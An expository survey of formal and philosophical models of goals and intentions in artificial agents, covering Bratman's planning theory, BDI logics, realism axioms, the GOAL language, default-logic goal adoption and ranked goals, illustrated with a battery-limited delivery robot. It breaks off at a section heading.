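# Representing and checking several goals and intentions at once in artificial agents

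## Beliefs, goals, intentions and policies

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Most useful agents have several goals at once, and some of those goals conflict. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the kind of air-traffic system that was being tested at Sydney airport. Such a system might have orders to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and get as much traffic as possible over the runway, and there may be no schedule that satisfies all three. The agent needs a way to represent its goals. Someone, or some part of the program, also has to check whether the goals are consistent with each other and with what the agent believes.

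Most of the vocabulary for describing an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions comes from the philosophy of action. Engineers can use words like "belief" and "intention" for parts of a program's state that serve a particular function, without deciding whether the program has a mind. Rao and Georgeff, for example, use "beliefs" for whatever component holds a system's information about its environment, whether that is a single variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

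### Why intentions are not just desires

A belief is something the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. A desire is something the agent would like to be true. An agent can have conflicting desires without being at fault. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman points out that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today while knowing that he cannot do both. A goal is a state of affairs the agent has chosen to pursue. Some formal models require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and others do not, which causes a fair amount of confusion between papers. An intention is a goal or course of action the agent has committed to. The agent uses it to guide further planning and does not readily reconsider it. If Bratman *intended* both to play and to finish his paper, knowing that he could not do both, he would be open to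 criticism as irrational.

Philosophers had often tried to reduce intention to some combination of desire and belief. Bratman objected that people settle matters in advance, sometimes between options that look equally attractive, and that the settled plan then serves functions that the desires behind it could not. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gave two reasons for having intentions about the future. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it before the moment of action, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

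His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he has decided on the flight, he has a problem to solve (how to reach the airport) and a restriction on the solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend then. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he needs to weigh speed against cost only at this point. This doesn't work if he reconsiders the flight whenever he learns something new, so an intention has to persist by default. But he must reconsider if he comes to believe that he cannot take the flight.

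In the 1984 paper, Bratman calls a person's intentions weakly consistent if they could all go into one overall plan without internal contradiction. They are strongly consistent if that plan also fits the person's beliefs, meaning roughly that the whole plan could be carried out while the beliefs are true. He holds that rational intentions should, other things equal, be strongly consistent, because a plan that cannot be carried out is no use for coordination. A person can meet this requirement without being confident of doing what they intend. For example, a forgetful cyclist can intend to stop at the bookstore on the way home without believing that the stop will happen, but should not hold beliefs that rule it out.

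The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes another view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, on which intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, so no separate mental state is involved. Bratman's view has had far more influence on agent design because programmers can build a state that persists and constrains later planning.

### The belief-desire-intention model

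Agents built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model store their beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed an early version, in which an agent's existing plans narrow the options it considers. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the usual cycle. The agent receives new information from its sensors and revises its beliefs to be consistent with it. It then generates desires from its beliefs and current intentions, drops those that look unachievable given its beliefs, and adopts the rest as intentions. For each intention, it selects a plan, usually from a library that a programmer wrote beforehand, and the plan determines its next actions. Rao and Georgeff give a practical version of Bratman's reason for storing intentions.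 An agent that recomputes its choice at every step may be too slow for a changing world, while one that never reconsiders may continue with a plan that no longer makes sense. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* formalizes the balance between these extremes by specifying when an agent can drop a goal.

A reader can find the goals in the code of a program of this type. *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020) describes a robot that carries mail around a university campus. When its battery needs charging, the robot adopts the goal "!dock", for which the program has two plans, one for driving to the dock from elsewhere and one for starting the docking action on arrival. Other designs store intentions as data. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) models an agent as a database of beliefs and a database of intentions, and requires the two together to give a coherent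 picture of what may happen. Its example is a household robot that intends to buy groceries in the morning and cleaning equipment in the afternoon. When the robot adopts the intention to buy groceries, it also comes to believe that it will be able to cook afterwards. If it drops that intention, it must also drop the belief, and perhaps other intentions that depended on it.

### A delivery robot with 50 units of charge

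Two goals can be inconsistent even if an agent can achieve each one alone. For example, a delivery robot has 50 units of charge and cannot recharge until its round is over. Delivering parcel A uses 20 units and delivering parcel B uses 40. The robot can make either delivery, but both would use 60 units. This total is a simplification, because deliveries to two offices on the same corridor would share most of the trip. The figures adapt a cleaning-robot example from a preprint of September 2020.

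The ban on recharging matters as well, because whether two goals conflict depends on the means the agent believes it has. Bratman, Israel and Pollack observe that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan to buy the book, since one could use a credit card. Likewise, a charging dock along the route could make A and B compatible.

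Logicians usually represent an agent's beliefs with possible worlds, which are the ways things could be as far as the agent can tell. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), an agent believes a statement exactly when it is true in every world the agent considers possible. The statement is a goal when it is true in every world in a second set, the goal worlds, and an intention when it is true in every world in a third set. Each world is a tree with a single past and a future that branches with the choices open to the agent. The agent considers more than one world possible when it doesn't know which one it is in.

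Suppose the robot knows its charge but does not know whether the receptionist is on duty. This gives two possible worlds, w1 (on duty) and w2 (off duty). The robot can reach A's recipient by the lift or the ramp, and either route takes 20 units. It has chosen A as its goal and the ramp as its route.

| | Branches in w1 (receptionist on duty) | Branches in w2 (receptionist off duty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
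| Belief worlds | A by lift; A by ramp; B; no delivery | A by lift; A by ramp; B; no delivery |
| Goal worlds | A by lift; A by ramp | A by lift; A by ramp |
| Intention worlds | A by ramp | A by ramp |

"The charge is 50" is true in both belief worlds, so the robot believes it. "The receptionist is on duty" is true in only one, so the robot believes neither that statement nor its denial. Each belief world has a branch on which A arrives and a branch on which B arrives, so the robot believes that it can deliver A and believes that it can deliver B. No branch in either world has both arriving, so it also believes that it cannot deliver both. The goal worlds, further down the table, keep only the branches on which A arrives, and the intention worlds keep only those that also use the ramp.

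Taken strictly, the table gives the robot one goal too many, because "the charge is 50" is also true in both goal worlds. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by allowing additional goal worlds that match nothing the agent believes possible. In their example, someone believes that having a tooth filled always brings pain. This person can have the filling as a goal without having the pain as a goal, provided that some goal world contains the filling and no pain. A family of formal rules known as realism governs how closely the goal worlds should follow the belief worlds.

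All of this concerns the robot's beliefs, which can be wrong. If its gauge reads 50 but the battery holds 70, the robot could deliver both parcels, even though doing so is inconsistent with its beliefs.

### Individual, pairwise and joint consistency

If the robot has three parcels instead of A and B, and each takes 20 units to deliver, it can deliver any two using 40 units, but not all three, which would take 60.

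The two cases separate three requirements on a set of goals:

- **Individually consistent:** for each goal, the agent believes there is a course of action that achieves it.
- **Pairwise consistent:** for each two goals, the agent believes there is a single course of action that achieves both.
- **Jointly consistent:** the agent believes there is a single course of action that achieves all of them.

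| Goals, with 50 units of charge | Individually | Pairwise | Jointly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver A (20) and B (40) | yes | no (60) | no (60) |
| Deliver three parcels of 20 | yes | yes (40) | no (60) |
| Deliver two parcels of 20 | yes | yes (40) | yes (40) |

Joint consistency implies pairwise consistency, which implies individual consistency, but the first two rows show that neither converse holds. The pairwise and joint requirements are the same for two goals and can differ only when there are three or more. Checking triples instead of pairs would not solve the problem. Five parcels of 12 units each pass every check on groups of up to four, since four of them need 48 units, but all five need 60 units and fail the joint check.

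Comparing goals two at a time is the obvious way to look for conflicts, and sometimes it is enough. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026) considers several control agents that share one setting of a mobile-phone network, each with a target range for some measured quantity. It proves that the ranges can all be satisfied together if every two ranges for the same quantity overlap. This holds because the range with the highest lower end overlaps the range with the lowest upper end, and every other range contains that overlap. Parcels are different because each delivery uses up some of a shared supply, so two deliveries can leave too little for the third even though neither conflicts with it alone.

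An agent can check whether its goals fit together within its charge budget by adding up the charge they need. When goals also interact through timing, place or the order of actions, the agent has to find out whether any single plan achieves them all, which can be much harder than finding a separate plan for each.

### Learned policies

Unlike the agents discussed so far, many agents have no list of goals to check. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number for each step the agent takes, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward large. The standard mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Training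 produces a policy, a rule that maps the agent's situation to its next action or to probabilities over actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while more general ones may use the whole history of states, actions and rewards (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*).

A learned version of the delivery robot might take in its location, its remaining charge and the parcels still on board, and output a direction to drive. The designer might set a reward of 1 for each delivery. With three parcels of 20 units each, the best possible policy delivers only two. The reward function still assigns a reward to each of the three deliveries, and this is not a fault. In this respect its terms resemble desires more than intentions, because they specify what counts as a gain but not which gains the robot will pursue.

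The policy is usually a neural network, which Agiollo and Omicini class as subsymbolic because it works through numerical weights rather than human-readable symbols. There may be nothing in the weights that corresponds to "!dock". An observer who sees the robot set off towards the first office cannot tell from that alone whether it will make only the two deliveries its battery allows or try all three and run out of charge in a corridor. If the policy's only input is the current state, it also has no separate place to store an earlier decision, so any persistence in its behaviour has to come from the way one state leads to the next.

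The intentions of agents built on language models can be partly inspected. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) locates them in structured plans, workflows and queues of calls to outside tools. Software can inspect a queue before anything in it runs. The paper also recommends a feasibility check, or a person's approval, before a candidate goal becomes an intention. However, the neural network that drafted the plan remains as hard to interpret as any other.

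Three questions remain. How can an agent represent several goals at once and keep them distinct? Should its goals, taken together, have to be consistent with its beliefs, given that Bratman himself describes a pair of linked video games in which it seems sensible to try for two incompatible ends? If so, how could a designer enforce this in a learned policy, which may have no list of goals to check?

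## Ways to represent several goals at once

Suppose the dispatcher gives the delivery robot parcels A and B, and the program has to store both deliveries as goals even though the battery has enough charge for only one. Some representations don't allow this pair of goals. Others allow it but differ on whether the robot then has a third goal, to deliver both.

### One set of goal worlds

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, as Rao and Georgeff describe it, each possible world is a time line, meaning one complete history of events. Let A stand for "parcel A arrives during this round" and B for the same statement about parcel B. Each statement is either true or false in a given world, and GOAL A means that A is true in every goal world. It follows from this definition that two goals always merge (the symbol ∧ means "and"):

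1. Assume GOAL A and GOAL B.
2. Pick any goal world. A is true there because of GOAL A, and B is true there because of GOAL B.
3. So A ∧ B is true in that world.
4. The choice of world made no difference, so A ∧ B is true in every goal world, which is what GOAL(A ∧ B) means.

The argument does not assume that rational agents ought to combine their goals. The merging comes from using a single set of worlds.

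Rao and Georgeff's axioms give the same result without reference to worlds. Their rule of necessitation makes every logical truth a goal. Their K axiom makes ψ a goal whenever φ and "if φ then ψ" are both goals. "If A, then if B, then A ∧ B" is a logical truth, so necessitation makes it a goal. If A is also a goal, K makes "if B, then A ∧ B" a goal. If B is a goal too, applying K again makes A ∧ B a goal. Logicians call an operator normal when it satisfies both principles.

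Rao and Georgeff also require at least one goal world, a condition that corresponds to the D axiom. This prevents an agent from having both A and ¬A ("not A") as goals. If it had both, A ∧ ¬A would be true in every goal world by the merging argument, but it is true in no world, so there could be no goal worlds. Without the condition, if the robot had both goals, it would have every other goal too, including driving into the reception desk, because any statement is trivially true in all goal worlds when there are none.

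A and B do not contradict each other in this way, because both parcels could arrive in a world where the battery holds 60 units. They conflict only when some rule ties the goal worlds to the robot's beliefs. Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be one of the belief worlds. There is no belief world in which both parcels arrive, so GOAL(A ∧ B) would leave no goal worlds, and the robot cannot have A and B as goals together.

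With Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds, the result depends on how the designer writes the goals. "A arrives on some branch" and "B arrives on some branch" combine into "there is a branch of each kind", which is true in all the robot's belief worlds. The robot can therefore have both goals, but they are very weak, because they keep both options open without committing the robot to either. "A arrives on every branch" and "B arrives on every branch" combine into the impossible double delivery, and Rao and Georgeff's rule linking goals to beliefs excludes them.

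Rao and Georgeff mention that both necessitation and K can be given up by using the minimal models of the logician Brian Chellas. In a minimal model, the agent has a collection of sets of worlds, one for each goal, instead of one set for all of them. The robot's collection could contain the set of worlds where A arrives and the set where B arrives, without containing the set where both arrive. Rao and Georgeff kept the normal operators, but programmers, who store goals as separate items anyway, have mostly not used them.

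### Separate goals in a list

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues designed the programming language GOAL, which they present in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. Earlier agent languages stored goals as actions or plans to carry out, whereas the logics described goals as states to reach. GOAL stores states to reach. An agent's mental state is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩ in which Σ is the belief base and Γ is the goal base, a stored list of separate goal formulas. Σ must be consistent, and every goal γ in Γ must meet three conditions:

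- Σ does not entail γ, so the agent does not pursue what it believes it already has.
- γ is not a contradiction.
- If γ entails another formula that meets the two conditions above, that formula is in Γ too.

The agent believes everything that Σ entails, but its goals are only the formulas in Γ. The third condition draws consequences from one goal at a time. If A is in Γ, then so is A ∨ B, provided the agent does not already believe it. Having both A and B in Γ does not by itself put A ∧ B there, because neither formula entails it alone. De Boer and colleagues state in a lemma that an agent can have the goals φ and ψ without having the goal φ ∧ ψ. In their example, an agent has the goals of being at home and being at the movies, but not the goal of being in both places at once. GOAL even allows an agent to have both p and ¬p as goals, but only if it believes neither, since an agent cannot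 have a goal that it already believes to be true.

The robot can therefore store both A and B. But it could also store the goal of delivering a parcel that needs 70 units. The beliefs in Σ describe the present and the goals describe some later state, so the robot normally believes ¬A while it has the goal A. Checking goals for consistency with Σ would reject every goal the robot has not yet achieved. The definition contains no other check on whether a goal is achievable, so the agent can accept conflicting goals but cannot tell when they conflict. De Boer and colleagues suggest that linear logic, in which a premise can be used up, might describe resources more precisely, but they do not develop the idea.

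This matters more in the parcel example than in the evening-out example. An agent that gets home deletes "at home" from its goals, leaves for the cinema and has achieved both goals by midnight. The robot delivers parcel A, deletes that goal and sets off towards B's office with 30 units of charge, 10 fewer than it needs.

### Goals with times

The goals of being at home and being at the movies conflict because they leave out the time. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write goals as formulas about whole histories. The goal ◇home is to be at home at some point, and □home is to be at home throughout. Other formulas express the goal of keeping a condition true until something else happens, or of restoring it whenever it fails, such as "whenever the charge is low, recharge eventually".

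Written this way, ◇home and ◇movies are compatible, because a single evening can contain both. Even an agent with one set of goal worlds can have both goals, since they merge into ◇home ∧ ◇movies, which is possible, rather than ◇(home ∧ movies), which is not. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, similarly note that most agent programming languages lack goals that extend over time, so they often need inconsistent goal bases to let an agent reach conflicting states at different moments. The example of home and the movies is therefore a weak argument against merging goals, because a designer can handle it by specifying when each goal is to be achieved.

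Other conflicts remain, such as the one between □home and ◇movies. The robot's goals ◇A and ◇B conflict only if both parcels must arrive during this round. Without that deadline they are compatible, since the robot could deliver A, recharge after the round and deliver B on the next.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also separate having a goal from working on it. In their architecture, an agent adopts a goal in a suspended state, activates the goal when starting to pursue it, and may suspend it again when something more important comes up. The robot could keep B suspended while it delivers A, but someone still has to specify which goals can be active together.

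### Consistent subsets

GOAL never combines goals, even when they are compatible. Van Riemsdijk (2006), in *Cognitive Agent Programming*, identifies a problem with this. Suppose an agent has the goals p and q, and its programmer has written a plan that achieves both, to be used when p ∧ q is a goal. Under GOAL's definition, p ∧ q is not a goal, so the agent will never use the plan.

Van Riemsdijk instead counts φ as a goal whenever φ follows from some consistent subset of the goal base. For example, let p be "the robot is at the dock at noon" and q be "the mailbag is full at noon", and suppose one staff member has asked for p and another for ¬p. The table compares this definition with GOAL's rule and with a basic definition that requires the whole goal base to be consistent. It lists only the relevant goals.

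| Goal base | Whole base must be consistent | One goal at a time (GOAL) | Consistent subsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p, q | p, q, p ∧ q | p, q | p, q, p ∧ q |
| p, q, ¬p | not allowed | p, q, ¬p | p, q, ¬p, p ∧ q, ¬p ∧ q |

None of the three definitions gives the agent the goal p ∧ ¬p. This is the main thing to avoid, because everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent would have every goal. Van Riemsdijk looked for a general law for when two goals combine but did not find an informative one. The best candidate, that two goals combine when some consistent subset entails both, only restates the definition.

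This approach also fails to handle the robot's battery limit. A and B are consistent in propositional logic, so they form a consistent subset and A ∧ B counts as a goal. Adding "not both A and B" to the goal base does not help, because the subset containing just A and B leaves it out. The battery limit has to apply to every subset. Van Riemsdijk compares the definition to earlier work by David Poole, in which a conclusion has to follow from fixed facts plus a consistent subset of hypotheses. If the battery limit is one of the facts and the deliveries are the hypotheses, then A and B are each goals but A ∧ B is not, which seems right.

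Van Riemsdijk argues that an agent with an inconsistent goal base can still be rational because it does not pursue all its goals at once. It stores its intentions separately and adopts a new one only if the goal behind it is logically consistent with the goals behind its existing intentions. An agent that pursued every goal in its goal base would need that goal base to be consistent.

### Goals that depend on conditions

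The goals so far have been unconditional, but many goals depend on the agent's beliefs or other goals. The robot might have the goal of delivering B only if it believes the receptionist is on duty. Van Riemsdijk writes such conditions as goal adoption rules and interprets them with default logic, which Raymond Reiter developed for reasoning with rules of thumb. A default has the form "if φ, and if it is consistent to assume ψ, conclude χ". Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer later published this work, together with the consistent-subset definition, in the journal article *Goals in Conflict* (2009).

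The calculation goes as follows:

1. Leave out every adoption rule whose belief condition is false.
2. Turn each remaining rule into a default. The default applies only if the goals that the rule requires are present, the goals that it excludes are absent, and its conclusion is consistent with the other goals.
3. Turn each formula in the goal base into a default with no precondition.
4. Find the sets of goals that these defaults support and to which no further default applies. Each such set is called an extension.

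In one of van Riemsdijk's examples, an agent has two rules. If it believes it is raining, it can adopt the goal of taking the bus. If it has the goal of being on time, it can adopt the goal of not taking the bus. When both conditions hold, there are two extensions, one containing the goal of taking the bus and the other containing the goal of not taking it.

Default logic can also separate goals that do not contradict each other logically. Van Riemsdijk's example is a thirsty agent that should get coffee or tea but not both. The robot's version is:

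- If the charge is 50 and B is not a goal, adopt A.
- If the charge is 50 and A is not a goal, adopt B.

There are again two extensions, one containing A and the other containing B. With three parcels of 20 units each, the rule for each parcel has to exclude the case where the other two are both already goals. This gives three extensions with two parcels each. The designer has to work out these incompatibilities beforehand, because the rules do not calculate how much charge each delivery needs.

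Goals inside an extension merge and cannot conflict, just as in a normal modal logic. Conflicts exist only between extensions, and van Riemsdijk always evaluates a statement about goals within a single extension. For example, a robot might have goals A and B in different extensions, and a rule that if both are goals, it should ask for a second robot. If "A is a goal" meant "A is in some extension", then A and B would both be goals but asking for a second robot would not be, even though the rule's condition seems to be met. Evaluating one extension at a time avoids this because A and B are never goals together.

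One practical drawback is that a goal derived from a rule disappears as soon as the rule's belief condition becomes false, so it is less persistent than one in a goal base. Van Riemsdijk suggests leaving persistence to the agent's intentions. Rules that exclude goals can also leave an agent with no extension, and so no well-defined set of goals. Suppose that under one rule the robot adopts B unless recharging is a goal, and under another it adopts recharging whenever B is a goal. Adopting B leads it to adopt recharging, which removes the reason for B, and without B it has no reason to recharge.

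### Ranked goals

When there are two extensions, default logic gives the robot no reason to prefer one of them. Khan and Lespérance deal with this by ranking goals. Their agent keeps a list with one goal at each level, where level 0 is the most important. These goals may conflict or be impossible. The agent computes its chosen goals from this list, and these are Khan and Lespérance's counterpart to intentions.

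The computation uses paths, which are infinite sequences of situations in which each step is an action the agent can perform. It starts with all the paths that are possible as far as the agent knows, then goes down the list of goals from level 0. If some of the remaining paths achieve the next goal, the agent keeps only those paths and the goal is active. Otherwise, the goal is inactive and the set of paths doesn't change.

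Suppose B's office is on the ground floor and A's is upstairs. The robot's goals, in order, are to deliver B, deliver A, and stay on the ground floor for the whole round. Suppose also that there are only three courses of action, "A only", "B only" and "no delivery", and that the robot goes upstairs only to deliver A. Before it sets off, the robot learns that B's recipient has gone home, which makes delivering B impossible.

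| Level and goal | Paths kept at first | Status at first | Paths kept after the news | Status after the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: deliver B | B only | active | A only; no delivery | inactive |
| 1: deliver A | B only | inactive | A only | active |
| 2: stay on the ground floor | B only | active | A only | inactive |

At first the robot chooses to deliver B and stay downstairs. After the news it chooses to deliver A. Khan and Lespérance's own example follows the same pattern. An agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority, and knows that the PhD is incompatible with each of the other two. It chooses being rich and happy until it goes bankrupt, and then it chooses the PhD.

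This works only because the robot kept A on the list while A was inactive. In *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, an earlier paper by Shapiro and Brewka, an agent that drops a goal because it believes the goal is impossible may similarly readopt it after finding that this belief was wrong. Khan and Lespérance object that Shapiro and Brewka rank goals only partially. If two goals at the same level conflict, nothing determines which one the agent chooses, and its choice may change after an action unrelated to either goal. A strict ranking removes this problem, but someone has to provide it.

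A strict ranking also means that no number of less important goals can outweigh a more important one. If B is at level 0 and two parcels of 20 units each rank below it, the robot delivers B and has 10 units left, too few for either of the others. It makes one delivery when it could have made two. Khan and Lespérance's claim that their agents maximize utility is true only if utility means achieving the highest-ranked goals first.

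Chosen goals are also less stable than intentions in Bratman's sense. In the example, the robot drops its goal of staying on the ground floor, although the goal is neither achieved nor impossible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge this and describe their agent as an idealization that recomputes the best set of goals at every step. Bratman argued that agents need intentions partly to avoid so much recomputing.

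Goals merge again here, because the agent defines its chosen goals by a single set of paths. "Deliver B and stay on the ground floor" is a chosen goal, and so is each of its parts. To keep track of the separate goals, Khan and Lespérance define a primary chosen goal as one that comes from a single active level. Delivering B and staying on the ground floor are each primary, but their conjunction is not. The chosen goals are always consistent with each other and with what the agent knows. Knowledge in this logic is always true, so the logic does not cover false beliefs, such as those a robot might get from a faulty gauge. Khan and Lespérance leave these for later work.

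Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, combine ranks with conditions. Each of their rules pairs a situation with a list of alternatives in order of preference. On Saturdays, for instance, Alice would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, then to watch a movie at home. All three are desires, and visiting John is her goal. If she believes that John is away, she intends to visit her parents instead. Two rules can give conflicting desires. If their first choices contradict each other and Alice does not rank one rule above the other, neither rule produces a goal, whereas default logic would give an extension for each. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time to compute all these attitudes grows only linearly with the size of the theory, while van Riemsdijk left the complexity of computing extensions as an open question.

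Governatori and colleagues treat lower-ranked alternatives as substitutes, so under the rule "deliver B, or failing that A", a robot with 60 units of charge would intend to deliver only B. Khan and Lespérance treat lower-ranked goals as additional, so the same robot would deliver both parcels.

### Goals that are true in the same worlds

Another problem arises when two descriptions are true in the same worlds. The robot's three courses of action leave it with 50, 30 or 10 units at the end of the round. A therefore arrives in exactly those worlds where the round ends with 30 units left. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a robot that has A as a goal also has the goal of finishing with 30 units. If the robot found a shortcut to A's office that used only 12 units, and it really had this second goal, it would have a reason to drive around until it had used another 8.

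Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, build a logic that blocks such inferences. "Hyperintensional" means that the logic can distinguish statements even when they are true in all the same worlds. It rejects four principles:

- If φ logically entails ψ, whoever intends φ intends ψ.
- If "φ implies ψ" is necessary or known, whoever intends φ intends ψ.
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, whoever intends one intends the other.
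- If the equivalence of φ and ψ is necessary or known, whoever intends one intends the other.

Khaitovich and Özgün give two reasons why the principles about entailment fail. First, the agent may not know what follows from its intention. For example, someone can intend to keep a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine if they have never heard of it. Second, the agent may know what follows but have no control over it. They also use lack of control to argue against the principles about equivalence. In their example, a citizen knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so she knows that she pays her taxes if and only if they fund the ceremonies. She intends to pay her taxes but need not intend to fund the ceremonies.

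Their solution makes intention depend on the decision the agent is trying to make. An agent intends φ if φ is true in every world that fulfils its intentions and φ is at least a partial solution to its current decision problem. The model treats decision problems as basic objects and lists separately which problems each simple statement helps to solve, so two statements can be true in exactly the same worlds and still solve different problems. The proof that all four principles fail uses a model with a single world where p and q are both true. Only p helps to solve the agent's problem, so the agent intends p but not q. If the robot's problem is which parcels to deliver, A is a partial solution and "finish with 30 units" is not, so the robot intends only A.

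An earlier theory by Beddor and Goldstein also made intentions depend on a decision problem, but it represented the problem as a division of the possible worlds into groups, so it could not separate two simple statements that are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün avoid this limitation by requiring the modeller to specify which statements solve which problems. As a result, the logic does not explain why "finish with 30 units" is not a solution. Lack of control cannot always be the explanation, because in another of their examples a ticket clerk intends to sell the ticket for train (2;13) but does not intend to sell a ticket for a train leaving at 13:00, although the clerk knows that this is the same train. The clerk controls the departure time just as much as the train number, but is not thinking about the time.

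None of this helps with conflicting goals. Khaitovich and Özgün keep the axioms that intentions are consistent and that they agglomerate, which means an agent that intends A and intends B also intends A ∧ B. Their robot therefore cannot intend both deliveries if the battery limit holds in every world. They leave beliefs for future work, so the logic cannot yet express the requirement that an agent's intentions fit its beliefs.

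The table compares what each representation can express. "Conflict" means that the agent can store two goals that it cannot achieve together. "Conditions" means that the representation has a built-in way for the agent to adopt a goal when it has a particular belief or another goal.

| Representation | Conflict | Priority | Time | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One set of goal worlds (Cohen and Levesque; Rao and Georgeff) | no, except as open branches | no | yes | no |
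| Goal base in GOAL (de Boer and colleagues) | yes | no | no | through an "adopt" action |
| Consistent subsets (van Riemsdijk) | yes | no | no | no |
| Default rules (van Riemsdijk) | yes, in separate extensions | no | no | yes |
| Ranked goals (Khan and Lespérance) | yes, but not among chosen goals | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked alternatives (Governatori and colleagues) | yes, among desires | yes | no | yes |
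| Hyperintensional intentions (Khaitovich and Özgün) | no | no | no | no |

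## What it means for goals to be consistent with beliefs

Bratman's requirement of strong consistency is a form of joint consistency because it applies to all of a person's intentions together. Logicians have turned it into rules that link an agent's goal worlds to its belief worlds. The rules differ in how sure of success the agent must be. Logicians usually state them for one goal at a time, which makes their consequences for several goals together easy to miss.

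### Fitting intentions into one plan

Bratman holds that intentions must be consistent with beliefs because intentions serve coordination. He calls the ability to plan ahead a kind of universal means because it helps with very different goals. But a plan helps only if it suits the world the person is in, and people can only go by what they believe about the world, so the plan has to fit their beliefs.

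The requirement assumes that the beliefs themselves are consistent. Bratman also counts a conditional intention as realized if its condition is never met. The robot can therefore intend to deliver A if A's recipient is in and B if not, since this plan never uses more than 40 units.

Some beliefs should not count against a new intention. Suppose the robot believes it will not pass the mailroom this round, but only because its planned route goes elsewhere. Collecting a letter from the mailroom conflicts with this belief, but adopting that goal would change the belief. Adopting the goal of delivering both A and B, however, would not change the robot's belief about its battery. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) explain in *BDI Logics* that Bratman excludes an option that conflicts with the agent's beliefs only if the conflict would remain after the agent adopted the option. Rao and Georgeff's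 branching worlds suit this distinction because a belief world contains every branch open to the agent, including those it does not plan to take.

### Three rules for goal worlds

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, where each world is a time line, every goal world must be one of the belief worlds. This is realism, or plain realism where it needs distinguishing from the other rules. Its axiom is (→ means "if … then"):

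BEL φ → GOAL φ

Consistency between goals and beliefs follows from this condition, even though the condition looks backwards. If the robot believes that A will not arrive, then A's not arriving is one of its goals. Goals cannot contradict each other, so A's arrival is not a goal. The robot can therefore have A's arrival as a goal only if it does not believe that A will not arrive. It need not believe that A will arrive. Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, calls an agent of this kind enthusiastic.

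The fault of plain realism is that everything the agent believes becomes a goal. An agent that believes the earth is round has the earth's being round as a goal. The side effects of its goals become goals too, as in the example of the dentist:

1. The patient has the goal of getting a tooth filled.
2. The patient believes that if the tooth is filled, there will be pain.
3. By plain realism, "if the tooth is filled, there will be pain" is also a goal.
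4. Goals are closed under implication, so pain is a goal.

This is the side-effect problem. In Fasli's version, an agent intends to bomb a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school. Under realism, the agent also intends to kill the children.

Cohen and Levesque answer that an intention, unlike a goal in this thin sense, must persist until the agent believes that it is achieved or impossible. A patient who might later stop believing that fillings hurt, and would then drop the goal of pain, therefore does not intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff object that this does not solve the problem for a patient who always believes that fillings hurt. Meyer and colleagues describe another solution, by Su and colleagues, which changes the logic of preference so that the inference fails. The drawback is that an agent can then prefer φ ∧ ψ without preferring φ.

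Rao and Georgeff's own rule is strong realism. For every belief world, there must be a goal world that is a sub-world of it, meaning the same tree with the same facts but possibly fewer branches. The axiom is:

GOAL α → BEL α

Here α has to be a statement that some option exists, such as "A arrives on some branch". The axiom holds for such statements because every belief world has a goal world as a sub-world. If α is a goal, A arrives on some branch of that sub-world. The belief world contains the same branch, so α is true in the belief world too. The argument fails for "A arrives on every branch", because cutting branches can make this true in the goal world when it was false in the belief world. The agent can therefore aim to make A's arrival inevitable while believing only that it is possible.

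The axioms for plain and strong realism look like converses, which Meyer and colleagues call confusing. They trace the difference to how the two theories represent time. Cohen and Levesque put each possible future in a separate world, so an agent chooses among futures by discarding worlds. Rao and Georgeff represent an agent's options as branches within one world, so the agent chooses by cutting branches. Their agent should not discard whole worlds, because each is a way things might be that it cannot rule out. Meyer and colleagues add to the confusion by also using "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's rule.

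Strong realism avoids the side-effect problem because Rao and Georgeff allow extra goal worlds, such as one where the patient gets a filling without pain. The patient can still use the belief about pain when planning, and so bring a painkiller.

The strong realist agent, which Fasli calls cautious, can be too cautious. If the robot considers it possible, however unlikely, that A's recipient has left the building, then one of its belief worlds has no branch on which A arrives, so delivering A cannot be a goal. Fasli suggests that such caution suits an air-traffic controller but not an agent that trades shares.

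Weak realism requires only that the goal worlds and the belief worlds overlap. Its axiom is the consistency condition that plain realism implied:

GOAL φ → ¬BEL ¬φ

Fasli describes the resulting agent as balanced. It does not have to adopt its beliefs as goals, because some goal worlds can lie outside the belief worlds, and it can take risks, because its goal worlds and belief worlds need to share only one world. But this is a weak requirement. If the robot considers a hundred time lines possible and A arrives in only one of them, weak realism lets it pursue A just as if A arrived in all of them.

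### The asymmetry thesis

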